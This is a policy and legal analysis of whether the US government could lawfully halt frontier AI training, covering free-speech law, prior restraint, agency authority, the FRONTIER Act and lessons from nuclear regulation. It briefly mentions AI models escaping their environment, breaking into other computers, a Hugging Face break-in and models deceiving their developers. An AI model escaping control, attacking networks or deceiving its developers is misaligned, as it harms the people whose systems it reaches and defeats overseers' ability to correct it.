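In later cases, courts have usually given more weight to the code's function. One appeals court let federal regulators require a seller of software for making trading decisions to register. In 2008 a federal judge upheld an engineer's indictment for illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, although the engineer argued that code is speech. Courts also upheld the federal ban on tools for breaking copy protection, even where they accepted that the code was partly expressive.

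The newest appellate ruling concerns a New Jersey law that restricts who may receive the digital files for 3D-printing guns. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous Third Circuit panel that upheld the dismissal of the company's challenge to the law. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) credits the court with a new five-factor test for deciding when the First Amendment covers code. "Purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use" falls outside the amendment's protection, according to a passage quoted by the gun-rights site Bearing Arms (2026).

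The Third Circuit's ruling upholding New Jersey's restrictions on ghost gun files was narrow. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint was too vague about what the files contained, Courthouse News reported, so a company that described its code more carefully might do better. The court refused in April to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment automatically covers code that communicates something, or covers it only if it shows further signs of expressiveness. A win for the company would help AI developers get a First Amendment claim into court, but the government could still regulate protected code if it had a good enough reason.

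### Algorithms, weights and the training run

Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, applies the earlier cases to AI. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supervised the paper, which the institute calls a starting point on a subject outside its team's expertise. Mark thinks the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, because engineers write them in readable languages, discuss them and teach them. He thinks it probably doesn't protect the weights, because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one and the numbers instruct a machine, not a reader. He likens the weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, to which the Ninth Circuit did not extend its *Bernstein* ruling. The essay on Lawfare similarly argues that there is no general right to distribute weights.

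The reasoning about weights is the shakiest part of Mark's analysis. Hardly anyone can read the data in a music file, yet a law against distributing a particular song would plainly restrict speech. Whether a file counts as speech depends partly on what it produces, and a language model produces sentences. Mark anticipates this objection. He compares a model to a skyscraper, whose plans are partly functional and partly expressive, but concedes that critics will call the comparison unfair because a model's function is itself expressive. A commentary from the think tank AEI goes further and counts a developer's decisions about training materials, design and guardrails among the human choices that shape what a chatbot writes, which would make training a model a little like editing an anthology.

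Scholars also disagree about how far the First Amendment protects AI outputs. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib (2024) places them in categories that receive less protection than ordinary speech. Mark takes a middle position, that the First Amendment protects outputs as the user's amplified speech but not as the model's own. According to a second Lawfare essay, rules aimed at language models must pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The advocacy group TechFreedom sees only narrow room for states to regulate outputs.

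Courts have barely begun to consider whether a model's output is protected speech. In May 2025, a judge in Florida refused to dismiss a lawsuit over a chatbot's alleged harms, but the company can still argue later in the case that the output is protected. The law firm Mintz (2025) therefore overstates the decision when it describes it as the first to hold that a model's output isn't protected speech.

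Most of this dispute would matter less for a halt in training. Mark's argument for protecting outputs depends on a user with something to say, and an unfinished model has no users. During reinforcement learning, much of what a model writes is code and commands that nobody reads. A halt would also leave the developer free to publish its algorithms and criticize the agency. The government may close a newspaper's printing plant over a gas leak, but not over an editorial. A halt because a model had broken into other computers would resemble the first case, and a halt because of its political opinions would resemble the second. Congress could make the distinction explicit by forbidding officials to base an order on the opinions a model expresses.

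Safety tests blur this line, since most of them examine text. A test of whether a model escapes its environment is about conduct, while a test of whether it explains how to make a biological weapon is about content. The difference could decide a case:

| | Content-neutral rule | Content-based rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it targets | How, when or where someone speaks, or what code does | A particular topic or view |
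| Test | Intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |
| What the government must show | A substantial relation to an important interest | Narrow tailoring to a compelling interest |
| Possible AI example | Halting a run whose model attacks networks | Halting a run because its model gives weapon instructions |

Mark expects approval rules to contain both content-based and content-neutral parts, and thinks that even the content-based parts could survive. He relies on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a group from training designated terrorist organizations in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that the organizations were about to attack the United States. Mark thinks a court would accept the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons on similar grounds but might find the risk of losing control of a model too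 abstract.

*Holder* fits less well than Mark suggests, because the government had already designated the organizations in that case as terrorist groups, while an agency halting an unfinished model would be predicting what a new system might do. But loss of control is less abstract than it was when he wrote, since a court could now consider the Hugging Face break-in.

### Permission in advance

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids expression before it happens, instead of punishing it afterward. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices would have required proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation.

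A law that requires a license to speak is also a prior restraint, but courts will accept one with enough safeguards. These come mainly from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that censored films. The law must set clear standards, require prompt decisions, let speakers go to court, and put the burden of justifying a refusal on the government. In a 2002 case about permits for events in Chicago's parks, the Supreme Court held that content-neutral licensing rules don't need these safeguards.

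Mark concludes that requiring approval for AI models could count as this administrative kind of restraint, while a ban on development would come close to the classic, forbidden kind. The first conclusion seems right. The second is doubtful for a halt in training, which would stop a computation that might later produce messages rather than block the publication of an existing message. Mark himself says the point depends on whether the First Amendment protects AI at all.

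Still, his advice to assume a high level of protection is prudent, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would hold up fairly well even then. Section 8 has a defined trigger and puts the burden on the Secretary of Commerce. Its hearing deadline is long for a speech case, but its more serious weakness is that it bars court challenges to provisional orders. Lifting that bar would remove much of the constitutional risk.

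The speech argument is much stronger against an order that restricts publication. An emergency order restricting deployment could forbid a company to post a model's weights online, perhaps along with readable code and documentation. An agency would be wise to ban publication and halt training in separate orders, so that the halt would remain in force if a court struck down the ban.

Developers could also argue that the reports an agency would rely on are compelled speech. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made that argument against California's AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A federal judge refused to block the law. But according to LawAI, a legal research institute, he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" and reviewed the law more closely than courts usually review disclosure rules. Confidential reports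 to a regulator should be easier to defend than public ones, because they don't force the company to speak to the public. This is a reason to keep an AI agency's incident reports separate from the disclosures it makes developers publish.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The Atomic Energy Act also raises a free speech problem. It defines "restricted data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Information can qualify even if it did not come from the government and no official marked it secret. A physicist who worked out a bomb design alone at home would have created restricted data. The act forbids people to disclose such data if they have reason to believe it will help a foreign nation or injure the United States.

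In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland maintained that his information was already public. The government sued to stop publication, using a legal theory that the lawyer Goodale considered unique in *'Born Classified'* (1979). Under this theory, the government had to show only that the article fit the statute's definition and that the magazine had the required knowledge. It did not have to show that it had classified the information or that anyone had leaked it.

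In March 1979, the trial judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979) blocked publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb, with an injunction he believed was the first of its kind in American history. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing the weapon, which only five countries then had.

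Warren rested the decision on a "disparity of risk". A mistaken order against the magazine would seriously damage free speech but could be corrected later, while a mistaken refusal to issue one might lead to nuclear war. He also distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers, where the documents were historical, the government had shown little more than possible embarrassment, and no specific statute applied. The Atomic Energy Act expressly restricted Morland's information.

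The argument about disparity of risk is too broad, because it favors the government whenever the imagined disaster is bad enough, however unlikely. An AI agency would still be tempted to use it. Warren at least had sworn statements from two cabinet secretaries and the physicist Hans Bethe about a weapon whose power nobody disputed. In an AI case, the two sides might disagree about whether the danger existed at all.

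In June, the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was already out. The government had mistakenly declassified two reports on hydrogen weapons and left them on the public shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. Warren refused. He held that the accident had not put the reports in the public domain, and that only Morland's article gave the public an accurate account of all three key concepts. He also noted his earlier finding that the injunction would have been justified even without the statute. That idea is alarming for publishers because it would let the government ask a court to suppress dangerous information that Congress had never restricted.

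The case ended before a higher court could rule. After newspapers published the information, the government dropped the case and *The Progressive* ran the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. Warren's opinion binds no other court, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the government may enforce the restricted-data rules against a magazine.

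Mark regards restricted data as a ready model for classifying sensitive AI research, but he expects courts to treat such a scheme as a classic prior restraint and uphold it only when the government has hard evidence of danger. The practical difficulty may be worse than the legal one. A country that obtained Morland's article still needed nuclear material and a weapons industry, while a company that learned a better training algorithm could use it on chips it already owned. Secrecy would therefore matter more for AI than it did for the bomb, and a single newspaper article or anonymous post could still break it.

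The act's licensing rules do not depend on secrecy in this way. The NRC can stop a reactor while its owner, its critics and every physics journal continue to publish. Barnett suggests that a long halt would require restricting research, but such restrictions would move an AI law away from the licensing rules that have worked and toward the secrecy rules that the government abandoned in court.

### Clear authorization from Congress

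Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. In the leading case, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency claimed that its authority to set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants allowed it to shift electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. The Supreme Court held that this phrase did not clearly authorize the agency to restructure the energy market.

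The major questions doctrine would almost certainly apply to power over AI training. Mark notes that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. Under the doctrine, Congress could still authorize a halt, but officials would find it hard to base one on an older law about something else.

The Defense Production Act is the most plausible candidate among the older laws. It lets the President give defense contracts priority, allocate scarce materials and collect information from companies. President Biden relied on it for his 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked before anyone challenged it in court. Mark argues that the act exists to secure supplies for national defense, not to prevent their use. On a generous reading, the President might use it to make cloud companies refuse unvetted customers. Ordering a developer to switch off chips it already owns would require a much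 broader reading.

The other possible sources of authority to halt training are weaker. The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes technical standards for AI but can't enforce them. The Food and Drug Administration can regulate AI in medical devices, but not the training of a general-purpose model. The government's emergency power over international transactions has an exception for "informational materials", which arguably covers AI models and their outputs, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. The government might reply that judges usually allow the President more room on national security. That argument would be strongest when the threat is foreign and weakest when an American company is training a model in the United States with American staff.

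Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with developers in Canada, challenged the government's authority to impose the June 2026 export controls. It sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company claimed that the order exceeded the export control statute and the emergency powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Four House members from both parties also demanded that the Commerce Department explain the order's legal basis, Lau and colleagues report.

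Legion had some basis for its argument. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that Commerce's letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreign nationals from every country. The letter also didn't identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

Commerce rescinded the controls a week after Legion sued, so the government could argue that the case was moot, meaning that the court had nothing left to decide. It had made that argument in an earlier dispute over gun files, telling a Texas court that Defense Distributed's claims were moot because the agency no longer regulated the files under the rules in question (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023)). Legion could answer that Commerce had reserved the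 right to reconsider, so the same thing might happen again. If the mootness argument succeeds in such cases, officials can use a doubtful power for two or three weeks at a time without a court ruling on it.

A statute written for the purpose would avoid most of these arguments. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act expressly lets the Secretary suspend the development of a frontier model, so a developer could hardly claim that Congress had not considered the question. The doctrine would still matter where the text is unclear. For example, it would give a judge who already doubted that section 8 covers a new run below 10^26 operations another reason to rule for the developer. The AI Kill Switch Act's power to order other proportionate measures looks much too vague to support a halt in training.

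Mark thinks the statute must clearly cover the steps an agency might take but need not list each one. For a halt, the statute should expressly authorize the agency to order a private company to stop training a model, including an unfinished model that nobody has sold or released, and should describe the danger that justifies the order. It should also state whether officials may halt the whole industry. Section 8 applies to one developer and one model at a time, and a Secretary who sent the same order to every company to create a general moratorium would invite a major-questions challenge.

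Even with clear authority, the agency could be slow to make rules. When it writes a significant rule, such as a new testing standard, White House review can take up to 90 days before the proposal and another 90 before the final version, with 30 to 60 days for public comment in between. Together these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. Congress can exempt an agency from these steps, and an agency can skip public comment for "good cause", though courts read that exception narrowly. An order to one company doesn't have to go through this process, so an AI law should let officials issue such orders before finishing their first rules, as section 8 does.

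## Regulators that are too lenient, too strict or too political

Since the 1950s, critics have accused federal nuclear regulators of protecting the industry, of overregulating it and, more recently, of taking orders from the White House. An agency that could halt AI training would face the same accusations, and some might be true. Congress can make such failures less likely when it decides who will hold the power.

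### One agency with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both regulating and encouraging civilian nuclear power, two jobs that often conflicted. In 1955 one commissioner worried that the technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation", according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history from a nonprofit that promotes energy innovation.

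The conflict was visible in the Lake Erie reactor project that later reached the Supreme Court. In 1956 the Commission's chairman told Congress that he had already agreed to appear at the groundbreaking, although the Commission had not finished the review it needed to authorize construction. This gave people near Detroit good reason to question whether he would judge the application fairly. The Commission then granted the permit despite its safety advisers' doubts. Years later, after the reactor had reached full power, a problem with its sodium coolant melted two of its 103 fuel assemblies. No radiation escaped, so the accident doesn't prove that the permit was reckless.

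By the early 1970s the nuclear industry wanted faster licenses and critics wanted stricter rules, and neither side trusted the Atomic Energy Commission to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave promotion to a new research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, and safety to the NRC.

The split helped less than its supporters had hoped. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission reported that "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" survived in key NRC offices below the top level. The accident seems to have changed the agency more than the split did. The NRC began stationing two inspectors at every plant, and it issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. But it could still be lenient, as its bargaining with Davis-Besse's owner showed.

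Congress and President Trump have since moved the NRC part of the way back. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the agency to rewrite its mission statement, replacing a reference to "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" with one to protecting the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. Burdick, Wagner and Gehin (2025), in *Recommendations to Improve Nuclear Licensing*, a report from the government's main nuclear research laboratory, welcomed the change and noted that the Federal Aviation Administration's safety mission also mentions efficiency. The new wording did not change the legal grounds for a shutdown order, but it could affect how a manager decides a close case.

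A rule that the NRC finished in October 2026 raises the same issue. It lets applicants for commercial licenses reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Departments of Energy and Defense. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued this could bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC answered that it would still review every application itself, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*. Reusing data is sensible if NRC staff can check how the other departments produced it. But when senators asked in May how the agency would check, its chairman, Ho Nieh, did not answer directly, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

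The select-agent program has a different conflict of interest. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the program that inspects laboratories working with dangerous pathogens, and both have such laboratories themselves. The CDC's suspension of the Army laboratory at Fort Detrick shows that it will stop another department's work, but is weaker evidence of how it would treat its own scientists. The two agencies can inspect each other's laboratories, but both answer to the same President.

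The FRONTIER Act would make one department both promote and regulate an industry, an arrangement Congress ended for nuclear power in 1974. The Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business, and its Secretary would decide whether to stop one of the country's most valuable companies from training its next model. The bill's new Under Secretary for AI Security might be more cautious, but the Secretary could overrule that official. The AI Kill Switch Act does better on this point because the Department of Homeland Security has no comparable duty to help the AI industry grow.

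### Did regulation make nuclear power expensive?

Other critics say that the NRC made reactors too slow and expensive to build, and some evidence supports them. The average wait for a construction license rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. A court ruling then required a full environmental analysis for each licensing decision, which added about two years to the cases already under way. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to get from its construction permit to its operating license, and the second took thirteen, from 1974 to 1987.

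Plant operators also complained about inspectors' behavior. In 1994 the consulting firm Towers Perrin found that the NRC's formal rules kept plants safe but that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. In its survey, 41 percent of plant employees reported retribution from the NRC for not going along with its requests. Several utilities had paid for the study, which is a reason for some caution, but the next year the NRC's inspector general found a related problem. Inspectors were supposed to focus on the issues that mattered most for safety but lacked a clear idea of how to do so.

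Some licensing steps are hard to defend. The law requires the NRC to hold a hearing before it licenses a new reactor, even if nobody objects. The Idaho laboratory estimated in 2023 that dropping this requirement would save about six months. The NRC has since shortened these hearings by holding them in writing.

But much of the delay had other causes. During the 1960s the Commission's caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by only 50 percent, so a shortage of reviewers caused part of the longer wait. Orders for new reactors had slowed before the Three Mile Island accident, as demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected and labor and financing became more expensive.

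The 2000s are a better test, because this time the agency prepared. Between 2005 and 2010 the NRC's budget rose from $669 million to more than $1 billion, and its staff from 3,100 to more than 4,000. By 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 reactors. They dropped most of the plans after a recession cut demand and shale gas made gas-fired power cheap. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan then revived public fears and took up much of the NRC's attention.

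The company behind Vogtle 3 and 4, two reactors in Georgia, applied for licenses in March 2008, and the NRC took nearly four years to grant them. The first reactor began commercial operation in 2023, about eleven years after getting its license, so instant approval would have left most of the wait in place. Regulation also caused some of the later delay, because the builders needed 180 design changes and had to take each one through the NRC's amendment process. Longstreth and colleagues trace this to a reform that combined the construction and operating licenses. The reform was meant to speed up construction, but it worked badly for a design that nobody had built before.

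Regulation seems to have raised costs substantially in the 1970s and 1980s but to explain much less of what happened afterward. The benefits of the stricter oversight are also hard to measure. In the 1980s American reactors ran a little over 60 percent of the time, against 74 percent in Germany. By 2000 they ran more than 90 percent of the time, so tough inspections didn't prevent the plants from becoming reliable. Whether the inspections helped is less certain, since the utilities also improved their maintenance and refueling.

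The NRC has alternated between being too lenient and too strict, sometimes within a few years. In 1997 GAO criticized it for tolerating declining performance at some plants. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut its budget by a third unless it became more flexible. In 2000 the agency replaced its oversight system with one that graded problems by their importance to safety. Both the industry and a former head of the Union of Concerned Scientists' nuclear safety project praised the new system, but two years after it was introduced, FirstEnergy found the hole at Davis-Besse.

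Slow rules also burdened laboratories that studied *Brucella*, but delay would hurt an AI developer far more. A reactor can run for 40 years or longer, so an extra year of review is short by comparison, while a frontier model may be out of date within a year. If an agency took 18 months to approve each training run, the limit President Trump has set for new reactors, the license would amount to a ban. An emergency power like the FRONTIER Act's avoids this delay because developers don't need approval before they start. A licensing law could avoid most of it with a narrow rule like the one for restricted pathogen experiments.

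### A commission whose members the President can fire

For most of its history the NRC had some protection from the White House. Five commissioners ran it, and the law was supposed to prevent a President from firing them for disagreeing with him. That protection weakened in 2025, when Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who supports nuclear power, warned that the firing could undermine public support for it.

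Two executive orders also increased the President's control. Executive Order 14215 made independent agencies send their important rules to the White House for review. As a result, the NRC can no longer publish draft wording before it formally proposes a rule, and the public often has only 30 days to comment afterward.

Executive Order 14300, which started the rewrite of the NRC's rules, described the agency as "throttling nuclear power development". It directed the NRC to reorganize, cut staff outside reactor licensing and make its oversight of operating plants less burdensome. It also set deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for license renewals. If the NRC misses a deadline, it can collect less in fees from the applicant, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). The order doesn't force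 approvals, because the NRC can also meet a deadline by refusing an application, but the agency now loses money if a reviewer needs extra time to understand a problem. The NRC's inspector general named reform "while ensuring regulatory integrity" as the agency's first management challenge for fiscal 2026.

The largest change came on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court held, six to three, that this limit violates the Constitution, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the limit.

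Lawyers differ on how certain it is that the President can now remove NRC commissioners at will. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) treats this as settled. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) is more cautious, because the case concerned only one agency. Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026), in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*, quote a Harvard specialist who makes the same point about the commission that regulates electricity and gas. In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence.

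The more confident reading is probably right. The majority treated making rules, deciding cases and enforcing laws against private parties as executive power, and the NRC does all three. An order to stop a company's work is a very clear example of that power. On the same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection from removal because of the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI commission would lack.

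The ruling may also affect officials who work under an agency's leaders, known as "inferior officers". The Court did not decide whether Presidents can fire them directly, and the Congressional Research Service notes possible consequences for the judges who hear cases inside agencies. If a President could remove members of the NRC's licensing boards for ruling against the agency, a company's early challenge to a shutdown order would give it much less protection.

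Chief Justice Roberts defended the result on grounds of accountability. Voters can punish a President who runs an agency badly, but hardly anyone can name an NRC commissioner. The majority also argued that officials independent of the President often become more obedient to Congress. Domenici's 1998 threat fits that description well. Making one person answerable for a decision as consequential as halting frontier AI has some merit.

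The drawback is that a later President can reverse everything. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, expects "dramatic swings in policy" when power changes hands, according to the Los Angeles Times' *For crucial federal agencies, the veneer of independence is stripped away* (2026). A developer ordered to halt training might wait for the next election, or donate to the candidate who promised to lift the order.

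After *Slaughter*, a commission differs less from a cabinet secretary than it used to:

| | Commission such as the NRC | Cabinet secretary under the FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can the President fire whoever decides? | Almost certainly, since June 2026 | Yes |
| Who issues an urgent order? | Senior staff | The Secretary |
| Who hears the first challenge? | A licensing board or judge, with the commissioners above them | The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses |
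| Does the other party have a seat? | Usually, by law, though a court might strike that down | No |
| How many people must give in to pressure? | A majority of the members | One |

The last two rows contain the best remaining argument for a commission. A President who wanted to halt a rival's company would have to persuade or replace several people, and the Senate would have to confirm each replacement. A member from the other party could also publish a dissent, which would alert reporters and judges.

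Congress could strengthen these protections without limiting the President's power to fire anyone. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts, or requiring a supermajority, which would often take a vote from the other party. Either rule could be dangerous when a halt is urgent, because empty seats or a partisan dispute might let a bad training run continue. Both rules would make more sense for extending a halt than for starting one. A single official could stop the work for a few weeks, and the commission would then have to vote to extend the halt.

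### Is there already an informal license for AI?

The Center for American Progress argues that the Trump administration has already taken control of AI model releases without a statute, citing the export controls on Anthropic's models and the limited launch of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called that launch "bad news" and said the company was working with officials to make the model generally available. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

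This worked rather like a license, though no official called it one. OpenAI had a product ready, held it back and released it widely after the government agreed. The company could legally have refused, but it had just seen what happened when Anthropic refused a request.

The Center is most worried about how a President could abuse such an arrangement. In its hypothetical examples, officials give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. They hold up one company's release while approving one from a competitor in which the President's family has invested, or they demand changes to a model's political answers. The Center also notes that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Defense Department's attempt to designate the company a supply chain risk, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the export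 controls were about security or revenge.

The administration's formal answer is that the June order makes participation voluntary. The order is also less inconsistent with the export controls than the Center suggests, because its disclaimer about licensing covers only one section and Commerce relied on a different law. Defenders can add that the government lifted the controls in less than three weeks, that OpenAI's wait lasted 12 days, and that both models had strong cyber capabilities. The Center itself concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

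That defense would be more convincing if the rules were public. Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center's article, reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration still had not released its voluntary framework on October 13. Nobody outside the process could tell which models the framework covered or who had access to it. Even a short delay can be unfair, and without published criteria a company cannot show that officials treated it worse than its competitors.

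The FRONTIER Act would make some abuses harder. An official who restricted a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk would have to use section 8, with its written findings, deadlines and criteria for lifting the order. A President who wanted to punish a company would need a Secretary willing to sign a false finding. The company's lawyers could challenge that finding, and a judge could eventually examine it. In June, OpenAI had no such document to challenge.

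The bill is weaker against favoritism through inaction. If the Secretary halted training at one company but ignored the same danger at another, the exclusivity clause would not help, because it restricts only actions, and courts rarely review refusals to act. The President could also fire a Secretary who insisted on treating both companies alike.

Publishing orders and telling Congress about them would help mainly by making favoritism visible. Members of Congress could hold a hearing or refuse to fund the department, but an order would stay in force while they argued. The Center goes further and proposes mandatory disclosure, access to courts and possibly a congressional override. An override would be slow if it needed a new law, since the President could veto it. A rule that ended any halt after a set time unless Congress approved an extension would give the President less power to prolong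 one, but a halt on a dangerous model could then lapse because Congress was deadlocked.

Publication also has to cover informal requests, because a law that required the government to disclose only formal orders would give officials a reason to rely on phone calls. Congress could require the agency to log every request to delay, limit or stop work on a model, and to publish the log after a few months. Companies would probably support this more than they would say in public.

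### Who would do the work

An agency also needs people who understand what they are stopping, and the NRC has been losing them. Its headcount fell about 16 percent, from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to GAO figures in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion piece that defends the agency's record. About 270 people joined and 740 left. Nine in ten of those who left retired or resigned, and the NRC dismissed only four. By spring 2026 new hires again outnumbered departures.

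Commissioner Bradley Crowell was much more worried. He told senators in May that the agency had lost 510 people in 16 months and added 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). He said those who left were the most experienced, and that interns and fellows would replace them. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026) reports that the administration's budget for fiscal 2027 would shrink the workforce by another 7 percent, to the equivalent of 2,606 full-time employees. That target is above the June headcount, so the NRC could hire more people and still meet it.

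So far the smaller agency has worked faster. It reviewed the construction permit for TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. It approved another small reactor in 14 months, when it had once expected such a review to take 36. Most of the officials and outsiders GAO interviewed were not concerned about safety or delays, but GAO thought it was too soon to assess the effect of the new methods. Crowell says the NRC has been fast because it has mostly handled one application at a time. He doubts that it can keep up when several companies apply with different designs, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*.

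The power to stop a plant depends more on inspectors than on how fast licensing is. In March 2026 the NRC was proposing to cut its annual inspection hours by 40 percent, according to an internal document described in *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026). The inspectors stationed at each plant would stay. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had caught significant safety problems that the plants had missed. The proposed budget would also cut the inspector general's office by 24 percent, according to FedScoop. That office exposed much of what went wrong in the Davis-Besse decision.

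Outside auditors have had limited success in getting the agency to change. GAO (2026) reported in June that the NRC had carried out none of the nine recommendations GAO had marked as priorities in May 2025. One area GAO singled out was how the agency uses risk estimates in its decisions, which was also a weakness at Davis-Besse.

The select-agent program has an easier technical task than a regulator of AI training would. Its inspectors can be trained to look for fairly similar things each time, such as locked doors, working air filters, respirators and accurate inventories. Nobody has a comparable checklist for deciding whether a half-trained model is about to deceive its developers.

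The closest thing to an expert federal staff for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology that tests models with their developers' cooperation. It is not a licensing agency and cannot order a company to open its data center. Because it is in the Commerce Department, its experts could advise the Secretary directly under the FRONTIER Act. They would still need legal access to training logs and model weights, and enough independence to tell the Secretary that a politically convenient halt had no technical basis.

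Hiring would be a problem for an AI office. The NRC's eight-step hiring process takes 148 days on average, and a third of its staff is already eligible to retire, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order and a first final order together last at most 135 days. If an AI office began recruiting when a crisis started and hired at the NRC's pace, it would still be waiting for its new experts when the Secretary had to decide whether to renew the halt.
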